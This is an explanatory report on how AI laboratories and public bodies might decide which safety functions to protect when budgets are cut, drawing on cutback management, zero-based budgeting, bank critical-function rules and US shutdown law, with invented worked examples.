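# Deciding which AI safety functions to protect when budgets are cut

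## What a safety function is and how it loses funding

An AI safety function is a continuing job that lowers the risk from AI systems, such as testing a model before its release or monitoring how people use it afterwards. The companies that build the most capable models run such functions, as do government testing institutes and cyber defence agencies. When money, staff or computing capacity runs short, the people in charge have to decide which functions to keep and at what size. Governments, banks and space agencies faced such decisions long before AI laboratories did, and most of the methods for making them come from those institutions.

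Most AI safety work falls into five functions. Evaluation before release tests whether a new model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. Managers can use the findings to release, delay or restrict the model. Monitoring begins after launch. Software and analysts search the model's traffic for misuse and for behaviour that the tests missed, and they produce alerts and a record of what went wrong. Incident responders act on these alerts by containing the damage, patching or withdrawing the model, telling the people affected and establishing the cause. Security protects the model from theft and keeps it inside the environment its developers intended. Safety research produces methods, such as new tests, training techniques and ways of reading a model's internal workings, that the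 other four functions use later, sometimes after several years.

The five functions depend on one another, which makes them harder to rank. If there are no responders, nobody acts on the alerts from monitoring. Evaluators who get no new methods keep running old tests on new models.

### Functions and teams

A safety function is a job, and the team that does it can change. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now separately responsible for biological risk and cyber risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*,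 which relies on the same Financial Times report, does mention staff cuts. On Constantin's account the work continues, but no single team oversees all of it any more. That may itself be a loss if comparing risks across subjects was part of the job.

A team can also keep its name and budget while its members spend their weeks on product launches or wait for access to models that they no longer get. An organisation chart is therefore weak evidence of whether a safety function still exists. It is more useful to check whether evaluators tested the latest model, how long they had, and whether anyone with the power to delay the release read the results first.

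### Four kinds of loss

Money is the loss that a budget records, but a function can also lose staff, compute or authority while its budget stays the same.

Managers often prefer a hiring freeze to layoffs because nobody has to choose whom to dismiss, but staff can still resign. *Literature Review on Cutback Management* (Raudla, Savi and Randma-Liiv, 2013), a survey of research on how public bodies shrink, cites a warning by Cayer that the employees with the best prospects elsewhere are the most likely to resign. The unit then loses people in an order that no manager chose, and it can end up short of a skill it cannot do without. AI safety specialists tend to have good prospects elsewhere because several laboratories compete to hire them.

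Compute is the processing capacity that training, research, safety work and customers all draw on. An evaluation team that keeps its salaries but loses half its compute will run fewer or shorter tests, and may miss abilities that a model shows only after long effort. Authority is the power to see a model early, delay a launch or publish an unwelcome finding. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes Google moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into global affairs. Critics feared that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Nobody has yet measured the effect of the move, but a team could suffer all of these losses even if no jobs were cut.

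The reason for the loss also matters. In a forced cut, funds have fallen and managers have to cut something. In a reallocation, funds are steady or growing and managers have decided that the money is better used elsewhere. If the OpenAI reorganisation reduced safety work at all, it was a reallocation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) puts the company's annual revenue at about $40 billion in August 2026, up from $24 billion at the end of 2025. According to Engadget, the reported motive was "streamlining" before a sale of shares to the public, after the chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked employees to cut back on "side quests". These revenue figures don't show whether spending on safety rose or fell.

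A growing budget can hide a shift of resources away from safety. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million of a $1 billion budget on safety, and two years later spends $150 million of $3 billion. Safety spending has risen by half, but its share of the budget has fallen from 10% to 5%, and the activity it is meant to keep safe has roughly tripled. A contingency plan that applies only when revenue falls would not take effect.

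### Why safety work is an easy target

Successful safety work prevents harm, such as a theft, but accounts don't record the harm that was prevented. They do record the work's costs, including salaries, compute and weeks of delay before a launch. The damage from a cut also appears late. A laboratory that stops safety research in the spring can still release its autumn model using existing methods, and may notice nothing until a later model behaves in a way that the old tests cannot detect.

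Direct evidence of this from AI laboratories is thin, but public bodies offer close parallels. Raudla and colleagues review several researchers who warn against deferring maintenance because it may eventually cost far more than it saves. The Office of Management and Budget (1977), which draws up the US president's budget, cautioned agencies about a "tendency to defer needed basic or long-term research" in favour of more pressing problems. Raudla and colleagues also cite Jick and Murray, whose list of seven common responses to cuts includes cutting the units with the least power to resist.

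Some of the five functions are probably more exposed to budget cuts than others. When incident response fails, people notice within hours. People also have commercial reasons to defend monitoring, since misuse upsets customers and regulators. Research and pre-release evaluation can fail without anyone noticing, so they are likely to be cut first.

### Across-the-board and targeted cuts

The American scholar Charles Levine began the academic study of these decisions with papers in 1978 and 1979 on what he called cutback management, which means leading an organisation towards lower spending and less activity. He observed that managers often refuse at first to believe the cuts are real, which he called the "Tooth Fairy Syndrome". Once they believe it, they can cut every function by the same percentage (an across-the-board cut) or cut some functions more than others (a targeted cut).

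Levine's case for the equal cut was largely practical. Targeted cuts require what he called "costly triage analysis", because managers must judge how much each person and unit will contribute in future. Managers can impose an equal percentage cut quickly, without that analysis. It also appeals to ordinary ideas of fairness, and shared pain may even help morale. Schick, also cited in the Raudla review, adds that evaluating programmes stirs up conflict just when officials need support. Public Finance Focus' *Top civil servants play an important role in finding cost-cutting measures* reports interviews with 26 senior Dutch officials, some of whom also used proportional cuts to press organisations to do more with less. The officials who cared most about resilience leaned towards targeted cuts, since it is often unclear when a proportional cut starts to do damage.

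The objections to equal cuts are serious for small technical units. Levine argued in 1978 that a cut that would immobilise a small specialised unit may barely affect a large unspecialised one. A laboratory cannot cut 10% of a four-person group that tests models for biological risk, because removing even one person removes a quarter of the group. Levine's 1979 paper added that equal cuts penalise efficient units, which have no waste left to cut. Behn wrote in 1980 that once an organisation has used up its slack, a cut of a given percentage reduces output by more than that percentage.

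In 1984 Levine wrote that equal cuts are probably appropriate in a cyclical downturn if they take no more than 7% of the budget in any one year and 15% over three years. The three-year limit rules out cutting 7% every year, since three such cuts would remove almost 20%. This is a rule of thumb for government agencies, and nobody has tested it on an AI laboratory.

A targeted cut can avoid these problems by closing or shrinking one function and keeping the others above their minimum level. A function's minimum level is the least money, staff or compute with which it still does its job. But someone has to do the analysis and repeat it the following year. *The rational approach to budget cuts* describes a university that made its cuts by a method close to textbook rationality but went back to across-the-board cuts in 1984/5. One administrator explained, "We felt we couldn't go through the whole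 process again."

Targeted cuts do not necessarily reflect sensible priorities. Most of the studies of US local government that Raudla and colleagues collect find little sign of equal cuts, and some find a shift towards targeting as the shortage deepens. Others find that officials cut whatever parts of the budget they can control. A safety function with few allies might lose less under an equal cut than under a targeted cut of that kind.

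### Zero-based budgeting

Zero-based budgeting makes the priorities explicit. Peter Pyhrr developed it at Texas Instruments, and Jimmy Carter brought it to the US federal government in 1977. The *Zero-Base Budgeting Manual* (1977) tells a supervisor to assume that the unit has no resources, identify the actions it must take to reach the department's goals, group these into "decision packages", and rank the packages by importance. A function usually has several packages, one for its minimum level and others for additions to it. Managers then fund the packages from the top of the list until the money runs out. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), zero-based budgeting was intended to link each level of spending directly to its expected results.

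In an invented example, a laboratory spends $120 million a year on safety: $35 million on security, $30 million on evaluation, $25 million on monitoring, $20 million on research and $10 million on incident response. The budget falls to $90 million, and managers rank the packages as follows.

| Rank | Package | Cost ($m) | Running total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security, minimum level | 25 | 25 |
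| 2 | Monitoring, minimum level | 15 | 40 |
| 3 | Incident response, minimum level | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | Evaluation, minimum level | 20 | 70 |
| 5 | Monitoring, rest of present level | 10 | 80 |
| 6 | Evaluation, rest of present level | 10 | 90 (the line) |
| 7 | Research, minimum level | 10 | 100 |
| 8 | Security, rest of present level | 10 | 110 |
| 9 | Research, rest of present level | 10 | 120 |

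Research gets nothing because of the order of the list. If managers moved its minimum package up to fifth place, the extra evaluation work would go unfunded instead. An across-the-board cut of 25% would have left research $15 million, well above its minimum, but would have cut incident response to $7.5 million, too little for it to work. The five minimums add up to $80 million, so the laboratory could have kept every function running.

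Zero-base budgeting has a mixed record. GAO's *Streamlining Zero-Base Budgeting Will Benefit Decisionmaking*, a 1979 report by Congress's auditors, found that the method gave useful information about managers' priorities but made preparing a budget more work. The federal government dropped it in 1981. The minimum level was especially hard to set, and some US states resorted to an arbitrary 50%, 80% or 90% of the previous year's request. An AI laboratory would face the same difficulty, because it would have to know how many tests its evaluators can drop before their finding stops being informative.

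### Protecting the ranking

Tiers are a coarser form of ranking. Managers sort functions into a few classes in advance, and every function in a class gets the same protection when funding falls. US agencies do something similar for a shutdown, when their funding from Congress runs out and most of their work must stop.

In critical-function analysis, which bank regulators use, a function is critical if stopping it would cause serious harm before anyone could replace or restart it. Whether a function is critical therefore depends on timing and the availability of substitutes, as well as the size of the harm.

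Budget design can protect a safety function's funding. A ring-fence forbids spending money given for one purpose on another, and a funding floor sets the minimum amount or share a function must receive. Multi-year funding and reserves keep a function running through a bad year, or at least give managers time to find another source of money.

Whoever can cut the budget can usually also change the ranking, which weakens all of these methods. In the example above, colleagues would notice if a director who wanted to save on evaluation overruled the list. But if the director moved evaluation from fourth place to eighth before the budget round began, the cut would look like an ordinary result of the method. Under a tier system, the director could do the same by moving evaluation to a lower tier. Under a spending floor, a company can count ordinary product security as safety spending and meet its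 target without paying for any new work. The head of each function also has a reason to call it critical, and if every function is listed as critical, the list can't be used to decide which ones to protect.

The usual remedy is to give control of the ranking to someone who does not control the budget, such as a legislature, an independent board or an outside auditor, or to require public notice and a delay before any change. These arrangements make changes harder but still possible, since legislatures can amend their own laws and boards can amend their charters. They differ in how many people must agree to a change, how long that takes, and who hears about it in time to object. Making changes harder also has a drawback, because AI risks change quickly. A test designed for the models of 2024 may deserve no money today, and guaranteeing it a minimum budget would take that money from monitoring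 or incident response.

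## How banks identify functions that must not stop, applied to an AI laboratory

Critical-function analysis comes from plans for the failure of large banks. In 2008 several governments rescued banks with public money because a sudden bankruptcy would have cut off payments, deposits and credit for people who had no part in the bank's mistakes. The rescues also gave other large banks reason to expect the same help and take more risk, which economists call moral hazard. In 2011 G20 leaders endorsed principles for handling such failures. Finadium's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Insurers* describes their purpose as reducing both moral hazard and the disruption a large institution can cause. The EU followed with a directive aimed at ending "too big to fail", according to Deloitte's *EBA critiques critical functions in recovery plans*.

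Regulators wanted to be able to let a bank fail while keeping the services that other people could not do without. To do that, they needed a list, made in advance, of those services and the staff and systems behind them. An AI laboratory facing a budget cut has a similar but smaller problem, because it needs to know what each of its parts supports before it chooses what to keep.

### The Financial Stability Board's method

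In July 2013, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions*. It defines a function as critical if a bank performs it for outsiders and its sudden failure would probably harm them materially, spread trouble to other firms or undermine confidence in the market. The FSB's method for identifying these functions has three steps.

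Analysts first ask who relies on the function, how badly and how quickly a stoppage would hurt them, and whether the damage would spread. The FSB would generally not call a function critical if stopping it would hurt only a few of the bank's counterparties, even if their losses were large. Activities that look alike in the accounts can differ in how quickly a stoppage causes harm. A company that pays its wages out of an overdraft may be in trouble within days of its bank's failure, whereas a company that has already received a ten-year loan is barely affected at first.

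Analysts next ask whether anyone else could supply the function in time. They look at how many other suppliers there are, what it would take to enter the market, and how long customers would need to switch. The FSB considers taking new deposits to be of low criticality in most circumstances, because savers can go to another bank. Access to money in a current account is more critical, since customers need it for everyday payments. Market conditions also matter, because a competitor that would gladly take on one failed bank's customers may be unable to do so in a general crisis, when it is short of money too.

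Finally, analysts judge how much the particular bank matters. Payments are vital to any economy, but a bank that handles a tiny share of them could probably stop processing them without much effect. Whether a function is critical therefore depends on the bank, so the FSB wants authorities to repeat the analysis for each one.

Each critical function depends on internal services that customers rarely see, such as computer systems. The FSB calls these critical shared services if their sudden failure would stop or seriously impede a critical function. Authorities identify the critical functions first, then the services that support them. If there are too many services to protect, authorities can rank them by how severely and how quickly a failure would affect a critical function, since some services can stop briefly without serious consequences. A central marketing department does not qualify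 as a critical shared service. A bank cannot run without facilities management, but that does not qualify either if an outside company could easily take it over. The FSB notes that keeping key staff is likely to be important where a service depends on knowledge that only insiders have.

Banks now buy more of these services from outside technology companies, so the FSB supplemented its guidance in March 2024, according to FIN's *FSB adds to guidance on operational continuity* (2024). An AI laboratory that rents its computing capacity depends on outside companies in the same way.

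The FSB cautioned that criticality is a matter of degree and that calling a function critical does not guarantee that it will survive. Customers should not rely on a function more heavily just because it is on the list.

### The EU rules and the final decision

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/778* (2016) turned the method into binding EU criteria. Article 6 keeps the FSB's conditions that a function must serve outsiders and that its sudden disruption would probably do serious harm. A function counts as substitutable if other suppliers can replace it acceptably and soon enough to avoid wider problems, which depends partly on whether they have the capacity and incentive to take it on.

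Under the same article, a function that is still running counts as disrupted if its extent or quality falls, unless the change is orderly. At an AI laboratory, this would cover an evaluation team that quietly halved its tests, but perhaps not one that handed half of them to a competent contractor under a plan.

The regulation also distinguishes critical functions from core business lines, which matter to the bank because they bring in revenue or profit or make the business more valuable. A bank may have strong reasons to protect a profitable business that the public could easily do without. The FSB had already warned that firms might use "critical" to mean important to themselves.

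For this reason, a public authority reviews the bank's own assessment and makes the final decision. For the largest banks in the euro area, that authority is the Single Resolution Board (SRB). The SRB's *Critical Functions* describes a grid with four levels of impact and four levels of difficulty in finding a substitute. Of the sixteen squares, the SRB labels three "critical", five "uncertain", and the other eight "not critical" or "rather not critical". The SRB sets no numerical thresholds, and its staff reassess the unclear cases when a bank fails.

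The SRB does not accept compensation as a substitute for a function. A deposit guarantee scheme pays savers back but doesn't provide them with a bank account, so it doesn't affect whether deposit-taking is critical. By the same reasoning, insurance against misuse would not make an AI laboratory's monitoring replaceable.

### Impact tolerance

British regulators later asked a related question about solvent banks whose systems fail. In 2019 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the growing number of IT failures in finance. It wanted regulators to give clear guidance on how much disruption was tolerable, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *Report on IT Failures in the UK Financial Services Sector* (2019). SCL's *Disruption and consumer harm arising from IT failures in the financial services* reports the committee's warning that regulators could not let firms set their own tolerance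 too high.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued its policy on operational resilience in March 2021. The PRA's updated version, *Operational resilience* (2022), requires each firm to list its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. An impact tolerance is the greatest disruption the firm can tolerate, and it must include a length of time. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

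To set a tolerance, managers can assume that the service has already stopped and work out how long the outage could last before it endangered the firm or, for larger firms, the financial system. If the danger begins after five days, the tolerance can be no longer than five days. The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of the outage, so a manager cannot justify a long tolerance by arguing that a failure is unlikely. In one of the PRA's examples, a firm that holds securities for investment managers finds that an outage could harm its customers after six hours and threaten its own soundness after eight. It improves its systems to meet the six-hour limit.

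A tolerance can also cover partial failure. A firm may decide that a service must not run below a set percentage of its normal capacity for longer than a set period. For a safety function, this would add a time limit to the minimum level. An evaluation team might manage on half its compute for two months but not for six.

Firms also have to map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each service. *Operational resilience*, guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority, which applies similar rules on behalf of consumers, notes that firms usually have a backlog to process after restoring a system. They therefore commonly aim to restore it well before the tolerance runs out. An AI laboratory whose monitoring had been down for a week would likewise have a week of unexamined traffic to search.

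### What supervisors found

Grande (2017), in *6th Industry Dialogue*, presented the SRB's comparison of 71 banking groups' self-assessments of which functions were critical. Banks had used different methods and terms in 2016, so the SRB gave them a common template, but their answers still conflicted. In one country, some banks with more than 10% of the household lending market said this lending was not critical, while others with smaller shares said it was. The SRB found similar inconsistencies for other functions. Its teams challenged some assessments, and some banks changed their conclusions.

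Before the 2025 deadline, Britain's FCA found that some firms had left services off their lists because customers could turn to a competitor during an outage. It told them not to exclude a service on one factor alone. This is stricter than the FSB's test, under which a function that others can easily replace is not critical. The difference is probably because an outage is a shorter emergency than a bank failure. Customers may have weeks to move after a bank fails, but most cannot open an account elsewhere during an outage of a few hours. The FCA also found that firms set widely different tolerances and gave little explanation of where intolerable harm would begin.

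A year after the deadline, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reported good progress in all areas. But according to Covington's *UK Operational Resilience Rules* (2026), some firms said they could recover from any scenario, without evidence that they had tested this sufficiently. Others reported few or no vulnerabilities and gave too little information for the FCA to judge whether they had looked properly. Some maps still concentrated on IT, although a service can also fail because the people who run it have left.

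Banks in the euro area have kept improving. A&O Shearman's *SRB resolvability assessment of banking union banks in 2025* (2026) reports that most are close to meeting the SRB's expectations, but MLex's *Banks face further work on valuation, crisis transfers, EU resolution body says* (2026) reports that they still have work to do on separating or transferring businesses in a crisis. That is a serious gap ten years after the regulation, because an authority may need to separate a critical function from a failing bank to keep that function running. The SRB now requires banks to test their plans between 2026 and 2028. Most of the evidence so far concerns the quality of lists and plans, so it is weaker evidence that the functions would survive a real failure.

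The Treasury Committee's objection to firms assessing themselves also applies to an AI laboratory, but the bias may run in the opposite direction. A bank that calls a function critical may face extra requirements, including on how much loss it must be able to absorb, so it has some reason to keep its list short. In a laboratory's budget round, calling a function critical protects it, so the list is more likely to be too long. The SRB could spot unusual answers by comparing 71 banking groups, but an auditor of frontier AI laboratories would have only a handful to compare.

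### From a bank to an AI laboratory

Bank regulators protect a service because customers need it to continue, whereas most of a laboratory's safety functions protect people from the service it sells. The test of harm therefore has to assume that the safety function stops while the laboratory keeps its models in use and continues to produce new ones. If the laboratory also suspends the model, much of the harm may disappear. The PRA recognises a similar case in banking, where continuing a service may do more damage than suspending it if the firm can no longer trust the data behind it.

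In the FSB's terms, most safety functions are shared services because other parts of the laboratory use their results, and this affects how much protection they get. In the PRA's example, a trade needs clearance from the risk management department, so the clearance process has to be resilient but the rest of the department does not. A laboratory that copied this rule would protect evaluation only if a model could not be released without an evaluation result. If managers can release a model without one, a map of the release process will show no dependency on the evaluators, and the laboratory could close the team without delaying any product.

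Substitutes for safety functions exist, but they often take time to arrange. An outside company can test a model once it has access, compute and staff who know the system. Nobody outside the laboratory can take over its monitoring at short notice, because that requires access to private traffic. Research is easier to replace, at least in part, because universities and other laboratories publish their methods, though they can rarely study an unreleased model. The FSB's warning about general crises also applies, because if investment in AI fell across the industry, other laboratories and outside testers would probably be cutting their own budgets.

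### A worked example

This example uses an invented laboratory and invented figures. The laboratory spends 100 units a year on seven safety functions. These include outside reporting, which means telling regulators and the public about risks and incidents, and risk analysis, which means combining the findings of the other functions into a judgement of how dangerous a model is. The laboratory's managers have worked out a minimum level for each function and now expect to lose 25% of the budget.

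| Function | Present spending | Minimum level | After an equal 25% cut | Above or below minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 20 | 14 | 15 | +1 |
| Monitoring | 15 | 13 | 11.25 | −1.75 |
| Incident response | 10 | 8 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Security | 20 | 17 | 15 | −2 |
| Research | 25 | 12 | 18.75 | +6.75 |
| Outside reporting | 5 | 4 | 3.75 | −0.25 |
| Risk analysis | 5 | 4 | 3.75 | −0.25 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 75 | +3 |

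An across-the-board cut leaves five of the seven functions below their minimum. The minimums add up to 72, so 75 units would cover all of them, but research keeps 6.75 units more than its minimum while security and monitoring get less than theirs.

The laboratory could have absorbed a smaller equal cut, of up to about 13%, without serious damage. Monitoring sets that limit because it has the least room for cuts, with a minimum of 13 of its present 15 units, or about 87%. The analysis is most useful for budgets between about 87 and 72 units, where the laboratory can keep every function working only if it cuts some more than others.

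### When the laboratory has to do less

If the budget falls to 70 units, it cannot cover all seven functions, because their minimums total 72. Ranking the functions only determines which one fails. The laboratory can give up a function, look for 2 more units elsewhere, or lower the minimums by reducing the activity that creates the risk, for instance by releasing fewer models.

Suppose that the laboratory releases four models a year. Evaluation needs 2 units to exist at all and 3 more for each release, which makes 14. The minimums of the other six functions come to 58, and for simplicity they stay the same. The lowest workable budget is then:

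60 + 3 × the number of releases

The laboratory needs 72 units with four releases and 69 with three, so cancelling one release brings it within its budget of 70. With a budget of 60 units, it could release nothing new. Below that, it would have to withdraw models already in use to reduce the amount of monitoring and incident response it needs.

The same calculation applies to a growing laboratory. With a steady budget of 75 units, a fifth release would use up the whole margin. A sixth would raise the total required to 78 and push at least one function below its minimum, even without a budget cut.

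Fewer releases can reduce revenue and lead to another cut, and managers will object for this reason. That is a good reason to decide early whether to cancel a release, before the laboratory has paid to train the model. Deciding early also saves more safety spending, because cancelling a release after the evaluators have finished testing it saves almost none of the 3 units.

### Urgency, dependency and rebuilding time

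Many managers would first protect the functions whose loss would cause harm soonest. US shutdown law uses a similar test of imminent danger. In the example, a laboratory with a budget of 75 units that funded each function at its present level in this order would spend 10 on incident response, then 15 on monitoring, 20 on security, 20 on evaluation, 5 on outside reporting and 5 on risk analysis. Research comes last and would get nothing.

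If each function received only its minimum level, a budget of 75 units would cover research but a budget of 70 would not, because the other six functions need 60 units and a research team needs 12. Under an urgency ranking, research would be cut first, because its absence takes longest to cause harm.

The FSB asks how quickly the failure of a shared service would do damage and how severe the damage would be. Ranking functions by urgency addresses only the first question. Severity also depends on which other functions rely on the one that fails. Suppose that research closes and the evaluators' tests go out of date after a year. Monitoring may also suffer if it relies on researchers to recognise new kinds of misuse. Risk analysis and outside reporting would then pass on unreliable findings. A ranking that puts evaluation fourth and research last would therefore protect evaluation for only a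 year.

Dependencies also affect which functions rank highest. Incident response is the most urgent, but without monitoring, responders would learn of many incidents only from victims or journalists. A laboratory that funded incident response but closed monitoring would waste much of the money it spent on response.

Rebuilding time matters because a laboratory cannot always restart a function when it begins to miss it. Suppose that a function closes for twelve months and that managers start to rebuild it only when the money returns. The period without adequate protection is then:

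months closed + months to rebuild − months before the harm begins

The next table applies this to the invented laboratory. The time to rebuild includes finding a substitute, if that is quicker.

| Function closed for 12 months | Harm begins after | Time to rebuild or replace | Time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Hours | 6 months | About 18 months |
| Monitoring | Days | 4 months | About 16 months |
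| Security | Days | 9 months | About 21 months |
| Evaluation | 2 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| Outside reporting | 3 months | 4 months | 13 months |
| Risk analysis | 4 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| Research | 12 months | 24 months | 24 months |

Research now has the longest gap, although it ranked last by urgency. By the time its absence begins to cause harm, the laboratory needs another two years to restore it. In every row, rebuilding the function takes longer than it takes for harm to begin, so the laboratory cannot wait for signs of trouble before it acts. If outside reporting took one month to rebuild instead of four, managers could pause it for up to two months without serious harm.

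To decide whether a function is critical, the managers have to consider the severity of the harm as well as the length of the gap. A month without security, in which someone steals a model, could be worse than a year without new evaluation methods. A specialised research project that no other function uses may not be worth protecting, even if it would take five years to rebuild. In this example, the managers would have good reason to cover all seven minimums first, at a cost of 72 units, and only then debate how to spend the other 3. If they had only 70 units, they would have good reason to cancel a release before closing research.

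### If a minimum is wrong

All of these results depend on the managers' estimates of the minimum levels. With 75 units, the laboratory can cover a total underestimate of 3. If evaluation needs 17 units instead of 14, the budget still just covers everything, provided that the managers have kept the 3 spare units in reserve. If evaluation needs 18, the minimums total 76, and either one function must fail or the laboratory must do less. The budget would also fall short if all seven minimums were too low by the same percentage and that percentage was above about 4%.

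An error can also change how much the laboratory has to reduce its activity. Suppose evaluation needs 18 units because each release takes 4 units of testing instead of 3. With a budget of 70, the laboratory can then afford two releases a year instead of three.

The minimums can also be set too high. If security could manage on 15 units instead of 17, the minimums would total exactly 70, and the laboratory would have cancelled a release unnecessarily. The head of security probably supplied the estimate and has little reason to check whether it is too high. Slight overestimates would also weaken the case against an equal cut, which leaves incident response, outside reporting and risk analysis each short of its minimum by half a unit or less. If their true needs were that much lower, only monitoring and security would fall short.

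The laboratory could learn more by testing its estimates before it needs them. The FCA recommends that firms make their tests harder in stages, by removing more resources or extending the outage, until a service exceeds its tolerance. An AI laboratory could limit its evaluators to the staff and compute that 14 units would buy, then give them models in which colleagues had planted dangerous abilities. If the evaluators missed abilities they normally find, the estimated minimum would be too low. A trial of a few weeks would not show how many evaluators would resign after a year under these limits.

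## The US cyber defence agency: shutdown tiers, staff cuts and rehiring

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US government's lead civilian cyber defence agency. Congress created it in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its staff monitor the networks of other civilian agencies, coordinate the response to break-ins, publish warnings about software flaws, and help operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure defend themselves. CISA also has red teams, whose work resembles evaluation at an AI laboratory. They attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

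CISA now does AI work separate from that of the federal AI testing centre. It is building a classified system for judging which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny, according to Bhakta's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump signed an AI security order that gave CISA and other agencies more duties. The order sets up a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies are to find and fix software flaws at scale, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

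By then CISA had lost nearly a third of its staff and had just come out of a 76-day shutdown. A statute determines which kinds of work may continue during a shutdown. The administration chose some of the staff cuts, but many of the other losses depended on which employees accepted buyouts.

### The Antideficiency Act

Most US agencies depend on appropriations, acts of Congress that give them money, usually for one fiscal year ending on 30 September. If an appropriation runs out before Congress passes a new one or a stopgap, the agency has to stop most of its work. The Antideficiency Act, a group of statutes that Congress began to pass in 1870, requires this. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies had been spending a year's money in part of a year and then leaving Congress to choose between paying more and letting the work stop.

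The act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not yet provided. It also bars most unpaid work, because volunteers might later claim wages. Before the Attorney General issued an opinion on the subject in 1980, agencies did not think the act required them to close when funding lapsed. An official who knowingly breaks the act can go to prison for up to two years, so a manager cannot keep a research team at work just because closing it seems unwise.

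The main exception covers emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property. The Justice Department's *Government Operations in the Event of a Lapse in Appropriations* (1995) describes several changes to the exception's scope. The 1884 wording allowed extra work only in a "sudden emergency", and Congress loosened it in 1950. In 1981 the Attorney General required a reasonable connection between the work and the safety of life or property, and a reasonable likelihood that delay would compromise that safety "in some degree".

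Congress tightened the exception in 1990. Under the current U.S. Code, a regular government function counts as an emergency only if suspending it would imminently threaten life or property. The Justice Department responded by changing its test from "in some degree" to "in some significant degree".

These rules put staff in three classes. Exempt staff do work that still has money, for example from fees or a multi-year appropriation, and are paid as usual. Excepted staff have no current funding, but the law lets them keep working, usually under the exception for life and property. They are paid after the shutdown ends. Everyone else goes on furlough, a temporary unpaid absence during which they may not work even as volunteers.

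The Department of Homeland Security's *Procedures Relating to a Lapse in Appropriations* (2025) tells managers how to apply the exception. The risk must be "real, not hypothetical or speculative", and imminent enough that the work cannot wait. Research and administrative work that supports an excepted function may continue, but only at the minimum level the function needs. Bank regulators similarly protect the internal services that a critical function depends on.

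DHS keeps a separate list of essential functions that it must be able to perform in a disaster. That list is based on the department's mission and does not protect a function in a shutdown. During a shutdown, DHS uses a ranking based on the Antideficiency Act, and it may furlough an employee whom it has designated as essential.

### CISA in the shutdowns of 2025 and 2026

Before the shutdown that began on 1 October 2025, DHS published the number of staff each of its components expected to keep working.

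| Part of DHS | Staff | Kept at work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Service | 8,269 | 8,078 | 98% |
| Transportation Security Administration | 64,130 | 61,197 | 95% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 24,925 | 20,975 | 84% |
| Office of Inspector General | 766 | 302 | 39% |
| CISA | 2,540 | 889 | 35% |
| Science and Technology Directorate | 529 | 31 | 6% |
| Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office | 243 | 14 | 6% |

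These shares partly reflect where the money comes from. The emergency management agency, for example, has a disaster fund that does not expire at the end of the year. The shares also show that the test gives little weight to severity. The weapons office works on some of the worst harms DHS deals with, yet it planned to furlough all its civilian staff and keep only 14 uniformed personnel.

The 2025 shutdown ended on 12 November. DHS funding lapsed again for three days from 31 January 2026, and then from 14 February to 30 April. CISA furloughed about 60% of its staff, the largest share of any operational part of the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026). CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that the agency had paused or greatly reduced its proactive services, planning and work with industry.

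During the DHS shutdown, CISA maintained its catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting but could not start new operational projects, according to Briefly's *CISA Navigates DHS Shutdown With Reduced Staff* (2026). The remaining staff worked without pay.

In April, while the shutdown continued, DHS recalled about 1,200 furloughed CISA employees (Federal News Network, *DHS calling furloughed staff back to work despite shutdown*, 2026). Trump had ordered the department to pay all its staff from a $10 billion fund that Congress created in 2025 for costs related to border security. The administration had already used the fund to pay law enforcement officers during the shutdown. CISA's cyber staff returned because the department had multi-year money with a loosely defined purpose. The Congressional Research Service treats it as an open question whether existing law allowed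 this use of the fund.

Officials also have some freedom to decide which work is excepted. DHS's 2013 shutdown plan listed cybersecurity as an excepted activity. In 2026, CISA witnesses testified that most cybersecurity and infrastructure protection work was not excepted, although Congress had not changed the 1990 wording in between. The 2013 list does not show how many cyber staff kept working, so the practical difference may have been smaller than it looks.

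### Why the imminence test drops evaluation and research

Responding to a break-in that is under way easily passes the imminence test. A red-team exercise planned for next month might prevent a much worse break-in, but nobody can show that the attack would otherwise come during the shutdown, so the risk looks speculative. Planning, research, auditing and most training also fail the test for this reason, and DHS's 2018 and 2025 plans both list all of them as work that stops.

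An AI laboratory that used this test would probably keep incident response, live monitoring and basic security, and send home its researchers, risk analysts and most of its evaluators. This is close to the urgency ranking in the worked example above, in which research came last and received nothing.

The test is more reasonable for short shutdowns, which is what officials had experienced when they developed it. The lapses between 1981 and 1990 lasted from a few hours to three days, and very little research becomes urgent in that time. A 76-day shutdown would have been too long for the invented laboratory, where closing evaluation began to cause harm after two months.

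DHS can correct its list during a shutdown by recalling staff. To recall someone under the exception for life and property, a manager has to explain what would happen if the work waited, and the department rejects requests without this explanation. Such a recall also has to wait until the danger is close, which may be too late for work that takes months to produce a result. DHS's plan also provided for extra staff in some parts of the department if a shutdown lasted more than five days, with up to 500 at Customs and Border Protection but none at CISA.

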